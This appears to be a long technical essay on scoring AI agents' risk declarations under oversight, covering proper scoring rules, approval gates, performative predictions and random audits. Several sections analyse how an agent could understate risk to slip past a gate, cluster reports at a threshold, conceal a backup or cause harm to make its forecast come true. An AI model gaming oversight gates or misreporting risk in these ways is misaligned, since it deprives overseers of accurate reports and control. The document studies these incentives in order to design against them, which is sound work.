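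Uneven weights also affect which errors are penalised most when an agent can't judge a risk exactly. If the true risk is 5%, reporting 1% adds almost three times as much to this expected penalty as reporting 9%, while under the Brier score the two errors are equally bad. The designer gets some of the caution that a one-sided penalty was meant to produce, but the agent can't improve its expected score by exaggerating. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to build proper rewards that lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence in a language model's answers.

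The drawback is that training would hardly discourage an agent from reporting 50% risks as 100%, because the agent would lose less than a millionth of a point per action. The designer can raise that loss to 0.025 by adding a tenth of the Brier score, and the result is still proper because a sum of proper scores is proper. But this also reduces the ratio of the penalty for the worst miss to the penalty for the worst false alarm from 19 to about 7, so the designer has to decide how much it matters to separate very dangerous actions from moderately dangerous ones.

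The thresholds can represent different populations instead of different overseers. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) averages over patient populations while keeping the relative weight of the two errors fixed. That could suit an agent that moves between test environments and live databases, where the same command has very different chances of doing harm.

### Winkler's asymmetric scores

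Brier scores from different kinds of work are hard to compare. An honest agent that takes only routine actions has an average penalty of about 0.01, while one that takes only dangerous actions averages 0.25. The second agent's penalty is higher because its outcomes are harder to predict, not because it is worse at judging risk.

Under the usual scoring rules, an honest forecaster expects the worst score when the probability is 50%. But if harm is rare, an agent that knows nothing about a particular action should state the base rate, which may be far from 50%. Winkler's *Evaluating Probabilities* (1994) provides rules under which honest forecasters expect the worst score at the base rate instead.

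In the quadratic version, let *c* be the base rate and *y* the outcome. The score, this time a reward, is

$$S(r,y) = \frac{(y-c)^2-(y-r)^2}{T}$$

where *T* is (1 − *c*)² for reports above the base rate and *c*² for all others. Stating the base rate always scores 0, and a correct report of 0% or 100% scores 1. The rule is strictly proper. Winkler applied it to a large set of rain forecasts from the US National Weather Service.

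*Asymmetric, Closed-Form, Finite-Parameter Models of Multinomial Choice* (2016) stresses that Winkler wanted to account for what forecasters know, not for the consequences of their errors, so the rule is not a way to penalize misses more heavily. In the running example, with a base rate of 2.7%, an honest agent's expected total is about 362. Of that, 357 comes from recognizing that the 900 routine actions are safer than average, and less than 5 comes from the 20 dangerous actions. The rule weights each threshold below 2.7% about 1,300 times as heavily as each threshold above it.

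Winkler's score is therefore better for comparing how much agents know about their own actions than for expressing how bad a miss is. The overseer also needs to set the base rate beforehand. Meteorologists often use a "skill score", which measures how much a forecaster's average score improves on a simple reference forecast's. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, though gaming the Brier version brings negligible benefit over many independent forecasts.

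### Scoring LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH

A designer can also score levels properly by first deciding what they mean. Say LOW means a risk below 5%, MEDIUM between 5% and 25%, and HIGH above 25%. The score is the sum of the losses at the two thresholds. Multiplying everything by 20 gives whole numbers:

| Declared level | Penalty if harm follows | Penalty if no harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| LOW | 34 | 0 |
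| MEDIUM | 15 | 1 |
| HIGH | 0 | 6 |

Moving from LOW to MEDIUM lowers the penalty by 19 points if harm follows and raises it by 1 if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 5%. Moving from MEDIUM to HIGH lowers the penalty by 15 points if harm follows and raises it by 5 if it doesn't, so it is worthwhile above 25%. For the 1,000 actions, labeling the three kinds LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH gives an expected penalty of 558, compared with 918 for declaring everything LOW and 5,838 for declaring everything HIGH.

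An overseer could include this table in an agent's instructions. In OpenHands, that would change what some labels mean. For example, the correct label for deleting temporary files would usually be LOW.

Levels can also describe how bad the damage might be, and Taggart and colleagues designed their framework mainly for warnings of this kind. Suppose LOW means a loss of up to $100, MEDIUM up to $10,000 and HIGH anything more. The designer chooses a weight for each boundary between levels, and a single ratio of the penalty for a miss to the penalty for a false alarm. If that ratio is 19, the agent should declare the highest level that the loss has more than a 5% chance of reaching.

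Suppose an action has a 90% chance of a loss below $100, a 7% chance of a medium loss and a 3% chance of a large one. The chance of at least a medium loss is 10%, so the agent should declare MEDIUM, even though a loss below $100 is most likely. If the designer gives the $10,000 boundary four times the weight of the $100 one, the expected penalties are 4.18 for LOW, 3.18 for MEDIUM and 4.78 for HIGH. The weights determine how much an error at each boundary matters, but they don't change which level is best.

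Taggart and colleagues tried their method on two years of daily rain forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. They treated a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm and compared an automated system with the forecasts that meteorologists published. Their average penalties were almost the same, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. But misses accounted for 87% of the automated system's penalty and only 49% of the meteorologists'. Anyone who scores agents this way should look at the penalties for misses and false alarms separately, since two agents can have the same total even if one mostly misses risks and the other mostly raises false alarms.

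Some organizations combine likelihood and severity in a grid called a risk matrix. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) provides a proper way to score these too. The forecaster chooses a likelihood category for each degree of severity, and the grid converts those choices into a warning level that never falls when likelihood or severity rises. If the separate choices are recorded, an overseer could tell a likely mild risk from an unlikely severe one, which isn't possible with the single grade that Tang and colleagues used.

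### Scoring a stated amount of damage

If an agent declares severity as a number, the scoring rule determines which number it should report. For example, an action with a 98% chance of no loss and a 2% chance of losing $5,000 has an expected loss of $100.

Squared error leads the agent to report $100. The proof is the same as for the Brier score. The expected squared error is the squared distance between the report and the average, plus a term that doesn't depend on the report.

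A penalty proportional to the error leads the agent to report a quantile instead, as it did with the uncertain assessor. If under-reporting is penalized 19 times as heavily as over-reporting, the best report is $0, because the chance of no loss is 98%. If it is penalized 99 times as heavily, the best report is $5,000. An honest agent could therefore report $0, $100 or $5,000 for the same action, depending on the scoring rule. The overseer should choose one of these quantities and tell the agent which one before treating a low number as under-declaration.

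Squared error is the natural choice for an overseer who wants an estimate of expected harm, but large losses dominate it. After a report of $100, the penalty is 10,000 if nothing goes wrong and about 24 million if the agent loses the $5,000. A quantile is less sensitive to extreme losses, but it may ignore them completely. The absolute percentage error, which Gneiting found very widely used in business forecasting, doesn't work here because it divides by the actual loss, which is zero for most actions.

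The agent could also state a probability for each possible amount of damage. Gneiting and Raftery describe a score for such forecasts, the continuous ranked probability score. It takes the Brier score for the probability that the damage will exceed a given amount, and adds up these scores over all possible amounts. The agent has to report much more detail than a single number, but the overseer can then calculate whichever summary it needs.

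### Weak incentives when harm is rare

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, an honest report has the best expected score, but the margin can be small. If the true risk is 1% and the agent reports 0.1%, its expected Brier penalty rises by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. The honest penalty is 0.0099, so understating the risk by a factor of ten makes the score less than 1% worse. Over the 1,000 actions, an agent that reports 0% every time has an expected penalty of 27, compared with 26.3 for one that reports the base rate.

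Any other influence on the agent could easily outweigh a difference that small. If declaring a lower risk saves the agent even a little effort or delay, it may do better to understate the risk.

Putting more weight on low thresholds increases the penalty for understating a small risk. Under the tailored score above, the same understatement adds about 0.00075 to the expected penalty, nine times as much as under the Brier score, though both scores give a penalty of 1 when harm follows a report of 0%. Under the logarithmic score, it adds 0.014 to an honest report's expected penalty of 0.056, a 25% increase.

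But the logarithmic score also varies more from one action to the next. The agent would need about 2,000 actions under the Brier score, and about 1,100 under the logarithmic score, for the average advantage of honesty to reach twice its standard error. Those 2,000 actions would include only about 20 harms. So changing the score strengthens the incentive but can't make up for having few harms to learn from.

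Another problem with the logarithmic score is that its penalty has no upper limit. An agent that reports 0% for an action that then does harm gets an infinite penalty, and no later performance can bring its average back down. Decision Science News describes a remedy from a 1971 experiment by Winkler, who limited the penalty to about 6.9 by scoring any probability below 0.001 as 0.001.

This remedy gives all reports below the floor the same score. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that restricting a strictly proper score to a range of probabilities leaves it proper but no longer strictly proper. A floor of 0.1% would be fine for the running example, but it has to be much lower if the overseer needs to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million. With a floor of one in a million, the maximum penalty is still only about 13.8.

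Buja and colleagues have another reservation about the logarithmic score, which puts great weight on both ends of the probability scale. Simple statistical models can't fit every probability well, and this weighting can make them perform poorly at both ends. This may matter less for a language model, which is much more flexible. But if an agent has only a rough sense of risk, the designer would probably do better to put the weight on the thresholds the overseer uses.

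### When agents dislike risk

All of this assumes that the agent minimizes its average penalty. A risk-averse agent may accept a higher average penalty in exchange for less variation.

*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) gives an example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success. An investor pays the analyst 100 times one minus the Brier score. An honest report earns 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25. A report of 50% earns 75 in either case, so a sufficiently cautious analyst will report 50% instead of 75%.

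For an agent that declares risks below 50%, shading towards 50% means over-declaring. Liu and Saona use a standard model in which a number *θ* measures how much the agent dislikes risk. If its reward is one minus the Brier score, its best report satisfies

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\theta(1-2r)}$$

An agent with *θ* = 3 values an even chance of 1 or nothing at only 0.21. It reports a 1% risk as 10%, a 10% risk as 29% and a 50% risk as 50%. This kind of risk aversion inflates reports of low risks but doesn't pool them or change their order, so the overseer could recalibrate them.

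If the designer knows *θ*, it can correct the rewards instead. The method is to choose rewards whose value to the agent, after allowing for its dislike of risk, follows a proper score. For the Brier score, where *B* is the ordinary reward between 0 and 1, the corrected reward is

$$s = -\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\left(1-(1-e^{-\theta})B\right)$$

This still runs from 0 to 1, but it makes the honest report best for an agent with that particular *θ*.

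A designer who doesn't know *θ* has fewer options. Liu and Saona prove that only very crude rules are proper for every degree of risk aversion. Except for reports of exactly 0% or 100%, either the report has no effect on the payment, or the rule pays a higher amount if the outcome the agent called more likely happens and a lower amount if it doesn't. The second kind reveals only whether the risk is above or below 50%. In the running example, it couldn't separate the routine actions from the doubtful ones.

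Liu and Saona also mention a way around this from earlier work: paying with a lottery. Instead of a reward of 0.8, the agent gets an 80% chance of a fixed prize. Since the prize is always the same, the agent does best by maximizing its chance of winning, and however cautious it is, it does that by reporting its true probability.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to language models. Reinforcement learning that maximizes average reward doesn't make a model risk-averse by itself. But developers sometimes cap or compress extreme rewards to keep training stable, and this can distort reports in a similar way. Multiplying every score by the same positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which report is best, but other adjustments may, so developers should check that the score the model finally receives is still proper.

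## When the declaration decides whether the agent may act

An agent rewarded only by a proper score does best by reporting honestly. But in OpenHands, a HIGH rating also delays the action and may lead to a refusal, and both count against an agent rewarded for finishing tasks. An approval gate is any rule that uses the declaration to decide whether the agent may act without review, and it gives the agent a reason to understate the risk.

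### Shading the report and jumping the gate

Lovén and colleagues worked out how much less. In their model an agent states its confidence that an action will succeed. If failure counts as harm, declared risk is one minus that confidence. The agent wants an accurate report, with weight *w*<sub>C</sub>, and it wants approval, with weight *w*<sub>A</sub>. Let *p* be the true risk, *r* the declared risk and *q*(*r*) the chance of approval. With a task reward of 1 and the Brier score, the agent maximizes

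$$V(r) = -w_C\,(r-p)^2 + w_A\,q(r)$$

Suppose the chance of approval falls in a straight line as declared risk rises, so that *q*(*r*) = 1 − *r*. The best report is where the slope of *V* is zero:

$$-2w_C(r-p) - w_A = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = p - \frac{w_A}{2w_C}$$

If *w*<sub>A</sub> is 4% of *w*<sub>C</sub>, the agent declares every risk two percentage points too low, or declares zero if the risk is under two points. Some understatement always benefits the agent here. The Brier score penalizes the square of the error, so a very small understatement adds almost no penalty, while the gain in approval is proportional to the understatement.

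The logarithmic score distorts the declarations less near the ends of the scale. With the same weights, the agent declares a 10% risk as about 9.7% instead of 8%, and a 1% risk as 0.96% instead of zero.

Real gates tend to be sharp. Say the overseer approves anything declared at 5% or less and reviews the rest. Shading a 10% risk to 9% now gains nothing. The agent either reports honestly and gives up *w*<sub>A</sub>, or drops all the way to 5% and loses *w*<sub>C</sub>(*p* − 0.05)². Dropping pays when

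$$(p-0.05)^2 < \frac{w_A}{w_C}$$

With a ratio of 0.04, the agent will drop by up to 0.2, so it declares any true risk between 5% and 25% as exactly 5%. For the running example:

| Kind of action | True risk | Declared under the straight-line gate | Declared under the sharp gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| Doubtful | 10% | 8% | 5% |
| Dangerous | 50% | 48% | 50% |

The overseer set the gate at 5% to review the 100 riskier actions, but it reviews only 20, and the expected harms from unreviewed actions rise from 9 to 17. If the ratio were above about 0.2, the dangerous actions would also pass without review.

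The sharp gate produces a visible cluster of reports at exactly 5%, and about 10% of those actions do harm. But an overseer needs roughly 300 outcomes to tell a 10% rate from a 5% rate with a 5% chance of error either way. Detecting the straight-line agent, which reports 10% risks as 8%, takes about 2,200 outcomes. Lovén and colleagues show that the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap between the two rates.

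Whether training finds these reports is less certain. Under a sharp gate, an honest 10% is a local optimum, because small changes in either direction only lower the score. A model that adjusts its reports gradually could stay there. It leaves if its reports vary enough from one attempt to the next that some land below the limit and earn the reward. Lovén and colleagues prove that training then pushes reports away from honesty, but only for the Brier score and for symmetric noise of a common bell-shaped kind. They also found cases in which noise cut off at the ends of the scale cancels the push or reverses it. (Their experiment with language models, described later, selects among answers and doesn't train anything.)

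### Moving or hiding the threshold

An overseer who expects agents to understate their risk by 20 percentage points can lower the gate's approval threshold by the same amount. To allow actions with a true risk of up to 25%, it approves declarations of up to 5%. Actions with a true risk below 25% then pass and those above it go to review, just as if the overseer could see the true risks. Lovén and colleagues prove that when this works, no gate does better.

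Lowering the approval threshold to offset under-reporting often won't work, because the threshold can't go below 0%. If the agent will understate a risk by up to 20 percentage points to get approval, an overseer who wants to stop everything above a 5% true risk would have to approve only declarations of −15% or lower. Even if the overseer approves only declarations of 0%, the agent will declare 0% for any true risk up to 20%, so actions with risks between 5% and 20% still pass. For a cut-off of *x*, the method works only if *w*<sub>A</sub>/*w*<sub>C</sub>, the weight the agent gives to approval relative to accuracy, is at most *x*². At a 5% cut-off, the agent can care about approval at most 1/400 as much as about accuracy. The correction therefore fails for actions that should run only if the risk is very low, which is where overseers would most like to use it.

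The correction also assumes that every task is worth the same to the agent. Suppose one task earns a quarter of the reward of another. The agent will then understate its risk by up to 10 percentage points to do the less valuable task, compared with 20 for the more valuable one. A gate at 5% therefore lets through true risks of up to 15% on the first and 25% on the second, so no single threshold can hold both tasks to the same limit on true risk.

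Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, argues that keeping the threshold secret reduces the incentive to misreport but can't remove it. If an agent thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, it expects a declared risk of *r* to be approved with probability 1 − *r*, as under the straight-line gate. The agent then understates its risk by two points instead of by up to twenty.

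But an agent that has worked under a gate for a while will have a better idea of the limit than that. If it thinks the limit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10%, its best report is 0% for both routine and doubtful actions. Secrecy makes the reports worse in this case, because under the known limit of 5% the agent reported 1% for routine actions and 5% for doubtful ones, so the overseer could tell them apart.

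### The trilemma

Lovén and colleagues build on this model to reach a broader impossibility result, which they call the Behavioral Credibility Trilemma. If some of the most useful actions carry risks above the gate's limit, an agent can't always do all three: choose the most useful action, report its risk accurately and act without review.

Suppose the most useful action available has a true risk above the limit. If the agent chooses it and reports its risk accurately, the gate stops it.

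Suppose a user wants disk space, and the most useful step is deleting a folder that has a 10% chance of mattering to someone. The agent can report 10% and wait for permission. It can understate the risk as 5% and delete the folder without asking. Or it can compress the folder, which frees less space but is safe enough that the agent can report the risk honestly and proceed without permission. If no safer action exists, an agent that insists on both reporting accurately and acting without permission has to do nothing.

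To be accurate, each report has to match the true risk of that action. Ordinary calibration is too weak a standard, because an agent that declares the base rate of 2.7% for all 1,000 actions would satisfy an auditor and still get all of them through a gate that blocks declared risks above 5%. The agent keeps all its autonomy by reporting the same risk for safer and riskier actions.

The trilemma isn't very surprising when stated this way. A gate exists to stop some actions the agent would otherwise take, so an honest agent can't pass it every time, and an overseer who sets up a gate doesn't want full autonomy anyway. The formula for the size of the distortion is more useful to a designer than the impossibility result, because it shows how small the agent's stake must be for its reports to stay honest.

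### Taking away the agent's stake

Lovén and colleagues describe two ways out. Both give up some autonomy and keep the other two properties.

Under an arrangement called commitment, the overseer fixes in advance which actions the agent may take alone. The agent handles those and passes the rest to a delegate, such as a person or a stronger model. This keeps the work useful only if the delegate is competent, and reviewers who approve nearly everything are a poor delegate. Commitment also needs a mechanism that blocks the agent if it breaks the protocol. The payoffs alone don't stop the agent from reporting a 10% risk as 5%, so enforced honesty is an assumption of the theoretical model, which includes no method for enforcing it.

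The other solution is to have one component act and a separate critic report the risk. Developers train the critic only on accuracy, so it gains nothing from approval and a proper score works as intended. OpenAI's reviewer agent and Anthropic's classifier divide the roles in roughly this way, although they return decisions rather than scored probabilities.

However, the critic needs the same information as the acting agent, and Anthropic deliberately gives its classifier less. Small errors also matter more when an estimate decides whether the agent may act than when it is only scored. If a critic's estimates are off by two percentage points, its average Brier penalty rises by only 0.0004, but any action whose risk is within two points of the limit can end up on the wrong side.

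Boutilier's remedy, the third, still lets the interested party make the report. A compensation rule gives the expert a proper score minus whatever the resulting decision was worth to the expert. In the example, taking *w*<sub>C</sub> as 1, the developer deducts 0.04 from the agent's reward each time the gate approves an action. Approval and refusal are then worth the same to the agent, so only the score influences its report. Boutilier proves that every proper rule for an expert with a stake in the decision has this form.

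The developer has to know the stake, though. If the agent values approval at 0.04 and the developer deducts 0.03, the remaining 0.01 is enough for a drop of 0.1, and the doubtful actions still pass a 5% gate. The drop depends on the square root of the remaining stake, so deducting three quarters of the stake removes only half of the distortion.

Boutilier also notes that a misreport matters only if it changes the decision, so the score needs to be strict only near the gate. The tailored score from the previous section partly does this by putting most of its weight on low thresholds. Under that score, declaring a 10% risk as 5% adds 0.0074 to an agent's average penalty, about three times as much as under the Brier score. This is still well below 0.04, so the designer would also have to give the score more weight.

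Compensation has a side effect for agents that it doesn't have for Boutilier's experts, who only forecast. An agent also chooses what to propose. If it gets the same reward whether its action is refused or approved, it can propose a reckless deletion, honestly declare it dangerous and earn as much as it would for careful work.

### A one-sided penalty combined with a gate

A one-sided penalty pushes declared risk up and a gate pushes it down, but the two effects cancel at only one level of risk.

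Suppose the agent faces the straight-line gate and, whenever harm follows, is penalized *a* times the shortfall of its report from 100%. Raising the report by one unit cuts the expected penalty by *ap* but loses *w*<sub>A</sub> in approval. The cut grows with the true risk *p*, while the loss is the same for every action. With no other score, the agent declares 100% when *p* is above *w*<sub>A</sub>/*a* and 0% when it is below, much like the yes-or-no flag with a loss from delay.

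If *a* is 20 times *w*<sub>A</sub>, the cut-off is 5%, and the agent flags the 100 riskier actions. But if the user has gone to bed and a delay is three times as bad for the agent, the cut-off rises to 15% and those actions go through unflagged.

Adding the Brier score makes the reports less extreme. The best report becomes

$$r = p + \frac{a\,p - w_A}{2w_C}$$

With *w*<sub>C</sub> = 1, *w*<sub>A</sub> = 0.04 and *a* = 0.4, the agent declares:

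| True risk | Gate only | Penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |
| 10% | 8% | 12% | 10% |
| 50% | 48% | 60% | 58% |

A developer who checked only the doubtful actions would conclude that the agent was perfectly honest, even though it understates the risk of routine actions and overstates the risk of dangerous ones.

The mismatch is worse with a sharp gate. The same penalty of 0.4 lowers the highest risk that the agent will understate as 5% from 25% to about 21%, so the doubtful actions still get through. It also makes the agent declare the dangerous actions at 60%, though the agent was already reporting those honestly. Stopping the doubtful actions takes a penalty above 3. The agent then declares them at about 25%, the routine actions at 2.5% and the dangerous ones at 100%. The gate now sorts the three kinds correctly, but all the declared risks are wrong, and the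 penalty works only while the agent's stake in approval stays at 0.04.

### When the agent controls the outcome

An agent both predicts the harm and takes the action that may cause it, so it can improve its score by choosing actions whose harm is easier to predict. A weather forecaster can't do this because they don't control the weather.

Under the Brier score, an honest agent's expected penalty for an action with probability *p* of harm is *p*(1 − *p*). This is zero both for an action certain to be safe and for one certain to do harm. An agent choosing between a 10% risk and a 95% risk has an expected penalty of 0.09 for the safer action and about 0.05 for the riskier one. If it chooses only to minimize this penalty, it takes the riskier action and truthfully declares 95%.

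The remedy is a separate penalty *h* for doing harm, whatever the agent declared. Because *h* doesn't depend on the report, it leaves the best report unchanged. The expected penalty becomes

$$w_C\,p(1-p) + h\,p$$

For a safer action always to be better, this has to rise with *p* over the whole scale. Its slope is *w*<sub>C</sub>(1 − 2*p*) + *h*, which is smallest at *p* = 1, where it equals *h* − *w*<sub>C</sub>. So *h* must be at least *w*<sub>C</sub>. With *w*<sub>C</sub> = 1, the expected penalties are:

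| True risk of the chosen action | No harm penalty | Harm penalty of 0.5 | Harm penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

With half the required penalty, the agent no longer chooses certain harm over a 10% risk but still chooses it over a 90% risk.

The same condition covers an agent that can influence events after it has declared. Suppose it declares a 90% risk for a deletion and then discovers a backup. Restoring the files would prevent the harm but raise the agent's Brier penalty from 0.01 to 0.81, so it has an incentive to keep quiet about the backup. The incentive to do harm appears whenever the declared risk is above 50%, and it is greatest at 100%, where the penalty is 1 if nothing goes wrong and 0 if something does.

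For other scores, the harm penalty must therefore be at least as large as the penalty for declaring 100% when no harm follows. For the tailored score, that is only 0.053, because it penalizes false alarms lightly. For the logarithmic score, it is infinite, so no finite harm penalty is enough unless the designer limits the score. With Winkler's limit of about 6.9, the harm penalty must be at least about 6.9. The one-sided penalty has an advantage here because it doesn't penalize false alarms, so an agent never gains by making its warning come true.

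*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) derives a condition of this kind for software teams. A worker and a manager predict when a task will be done, and the worker decides how hard to work. If the score rewards only accuracy, the manager can predict a late finish and the worker can slow down to match it. The paper adds a term to the score that falls as the work takes longer. The condition is that this term must fall fast enough to outweigh any gain from matching a late prediction.

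The worry about harmful acts goes back to prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Di, Dimitrov and He (2019), in *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets*, note that the US Congress shut down a proposed market on terrorism partly because terrorists might profit from attacks they had bet on. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, discuss the same case and a company's internal market on whether a product will launch on time, which could reward sabotage. They call a mechanism "principal-aligned" if it never gives a participant a reason to act against the interests of whoever runs it, and they characterize all the proper scoring rules that meet this condition.

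Shi and colleagues prove that with *n* agents, the person running the mechanism may have to pay on the order of *n* times as much if it requires this kind of alignment. Roughly, this is because each participant who could cause the harm needs their own reason not to. If ten agents share a database, each should receive the full penalty for a lost table, because a tenth of it would give each agent too little reason to prevent the loss. This is less of a burden in training than in a market, because training rewards are numbers and not money.

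Agents may already have their own reasons to avoid harm. Di and colleagues model two employees who bet on their own project and choose how hard to work. If working hard costs more or less than slacking, within a certain range, the employees report truthfully and work as they would have without the market. If the two cost the same, the employees may misreport and change how hard they work. An agent that loses its task reward whenever it does damage is in a similar position to these employees, and the developer can count that loss towards *h*.

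A harm penalty also weakens the incentive to understate risk to pass a gate. Suppose a refused action brings no task reward and no harm. With a stake of 0.04 and a harm penalty of 1, the expected penalty for acting on a 10% risk exceeds the stake, so the agent does better to declare 10% and accept the refusal. It gains from acting only when the risk is below 4%, which is close to the overseer's 5% gate. If the developer raises the harm penalty to 4, the break-even point falls to 1%, and the agent will declare a 3% risk as slightly more than 5% to get the action refused. The penalty therefore works best when the agent's break-even point matches the overseer's.

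### Declarations that change what happens

A declaration can affect the outcome even if the agent does nothing further, because a high declared risk triggers a review, which may prevent the harm. Scoring-rule theory usually assumes that forecasts have no such influence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper in which McCarthy explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event.

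Suppose a dangerous action has a 50% chance of causing harm if nobody intervenes, and a reviewer prevents the harm with a probability equal to the declared risk. If the agent declares 50%, the actual risk falls to 25%, so the declaration is too high. Only a declaration of 33% matches the actual risk. But the agent gets the best expected Brier score by declaring 37.5%, when the actual risk is about 31%. It exaggerates slightly because more scrutiny makes harm rarer and the outcome easier to predict.

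That distortion is harmless enough, but in other cases the bad outcome is easier to predict. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw money if the prediction alarms them. In the paper's formula, predictions of 10%, 60% and 90% would each match the resulting chance of a run. Under the Brier score, though, the AI does best by declaring a run certain, which raises the chance of one to about 95%. Its expected penalty is then 0.054, compared with 0.078 for the best prediction that keeps the bank safe.

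Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper score, there are situations where the only honest prediction isn't the one that scores best. They also prove that under fairly mild conditions, an honest prediction almost never scores best. In their simulations with a quadratic score, errors above 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

An overseer can avoid part of the problem by asking the agent how risky the action would be if it ran without review. The declaration then no longer changes the risk it describes, but when a review stops the action, the overseer can't observe what the action would have done without review.

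Other remedies change the scoring. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the model and constructs a simple class of scores that removes the incentive to manipulate events. Hudson, in *Joint Scoring Rules*, scores several agents' predictions against one another. An agent that steers the overseer toward a more predictable outcome then helps its rivals as much as itself, so it gains nothing by doing so.

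There are also limits on what an overseer can ask. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study an expert who recommends an action and predicts its results, and a principal who always follows the recommendation. The principal can get honest answers about which action is best and how good it expects to be overall, but not a full set of probabilities for what might happen. (Making some decisions at random can loosen this limit.)

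When the only possible outcomes are harm and no harm, and the declaration has limited influence on which occurs, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a designer can choose a score whose best report is as close to honest as desired. No score can guarantee this with three or more outcomes. A gate that asks for the probability of any harm therefore has stronger theoretical support than one that asks for separate probabilities of minor, moderate and severe damage.

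## Scoring a declaration when the harm cannot be observed

Proper scoring rules require an observed outcome, but when an overseer blocks an action because the agent declared it dangerous, nobody learns whether the action would have done harm. This makes false alarms much harder to penalize than misses.

Suppose the overseer blocks everything declared above 5% and applies the Brier score to whatever runs. In the running example, an honest agent gets an expected penalty of 8.9, all of it from the 900 routine actions. An agent that declares 100% for all 1,000 actions gets no penalty, because nothing runs. If the overseer could see every outcome, that agent's penalty would be 973. So even if a designer picks a proper score to discourage exaggeration, blocking makes the penalty one-sided.

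If a reviewer approves some of the actions declared high-risk, the overseer sees the outcomes of those actions, but they are a misleading sample. Suppose an agent declares 100 actions high-risk, and the reviewer stops the 20 dangerous ones and approves the 80 doubtful ones, of which about 8 do harm. The observed harm rate is 10%, but it would have been 18% if all 100 had gone ahead.

### Apple tasting

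Computer scientists study this kind of one-sided feedback as the apple tasting problem. *Apple Tasting Revisited* describes a learner in a packaging plant who looks at apples one at a time and decides from their appearance which to taste. *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) defines the formal version, in which the learner accepts or rejects each item and finds out its true class only after accepting it. Allowing an action is like tasting an apple, so the overseer finds out about harmful actions it allowed but not about harmless ones it blocked.

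An overseer makes more mistakes while learning if it can't see whether the actions it blocked were harmful. Suppose there are 10,000 actions made up of 100 kinds of command, each occurring 100 times, and the overseer knows that either every kind is harmful or exactly one is harmless. With feedback on blocked actions, it could block everything and would make at most one mistake before identifying the harmless kind. Without that feedback, it can allow one command of each kind, which may let through 100 harmful actions, or keep blocking and perhaps reject 100 harmless ones. Either way, it may make about 100 mistakes, the square root of the number of actions. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, prove that mistakes grow at roughly this rate in a broad class of problems, even when the learner can choose the order of the items.

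### Why a fixed decision rule fails

An agent may have a reason to mislead its evaluator. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule can make honesty strictly best for every forecast if the decision maker uses the forecasts to choose an action deterministically, meaning that the same forecasts always lead to the same choice.

Hudson repeats their example, which fits an overseer choosing between two ways of doing a task, one with a 50% risk of harm and the other with a 75% risk. The overseer takes whichever option the agent declares safer and applies the logarithmic score to the declaration for that option. If the agent is honest, the overseer takes the 50% option and the agent's expected penalty is 0.69. If the agent instead declares the 50% option at 80%, the overseer takes the 75% option and never scores the false declaration. The agent's expected penalty then falls to 0.56,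 because a 75% risk is easier to predict than a 50% risk.

In the simplest case, a gate either runs an action or blocks it. The overseer can still penalize the agent for every blocked action without knowing whether the action would have caused harm. But if the penalty is always the same, the agent has no reason to distinguish a 10% risk from a 50% one.

### Random checks and inverse-probability weights

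Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) found the way around this result in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. The decision maker must choose at random, give every action some chance of being taken, and divide each score by the probability of the action it took. They compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who grades one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be graded, students will neglect the others unless the assistant gives the unlikely ones more weight.

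For a gate, the overseer can learn the outcome of a random 5% of the high declarations and multiply each of those penalties by 20. If *S* is the expected penalty under full observation, the agent now expects

$$0.05 \times 20\,S + 0.95 \times 0 = S$$

An agent that honestly declares a 10% risk faces these possibilities:

| What happens | Chance | Weighted Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| no check | 95% | 0 |
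| check finds no harm | 4.5% | 0.2 |
| check finds harm | 0.5% | 16.2 |

The average is 0.09, the same as if the overseer saw every outcome. For the 100 high declarations in the running example, the expected total is 12.2 whether or not the overseer sees every outcome. An agent that declares 100% for everything again has an expected penalty of 973, even though the overseer checks only about 50 of its actions.

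The weights matter because the overseer sees the outcome of every low declaration but of only a few high ones. Without the weights, an agent facing a 1% risk could escape most of the scoring by declaring 6%, which would cut its expected penalty from 0.0099 to about 0.0006. With the weight of 20, declaring 6% has an expected penalty of 0.0124, so the agent does better by honestly declaring 1%.

Checking only 5% of outcomes makes the score noisier. If the overseer sees every outcome, the honest agent's total for its 100 high declarations has a standard deviation of about 2.1 around the average of 12.2. With 5% checks, the standard deviation is about 11.3. Getting an equally precise average would take about 28 times as many high declarations but only about 1.4 times as many checks, so the overseer's waiting time increases more than its work.

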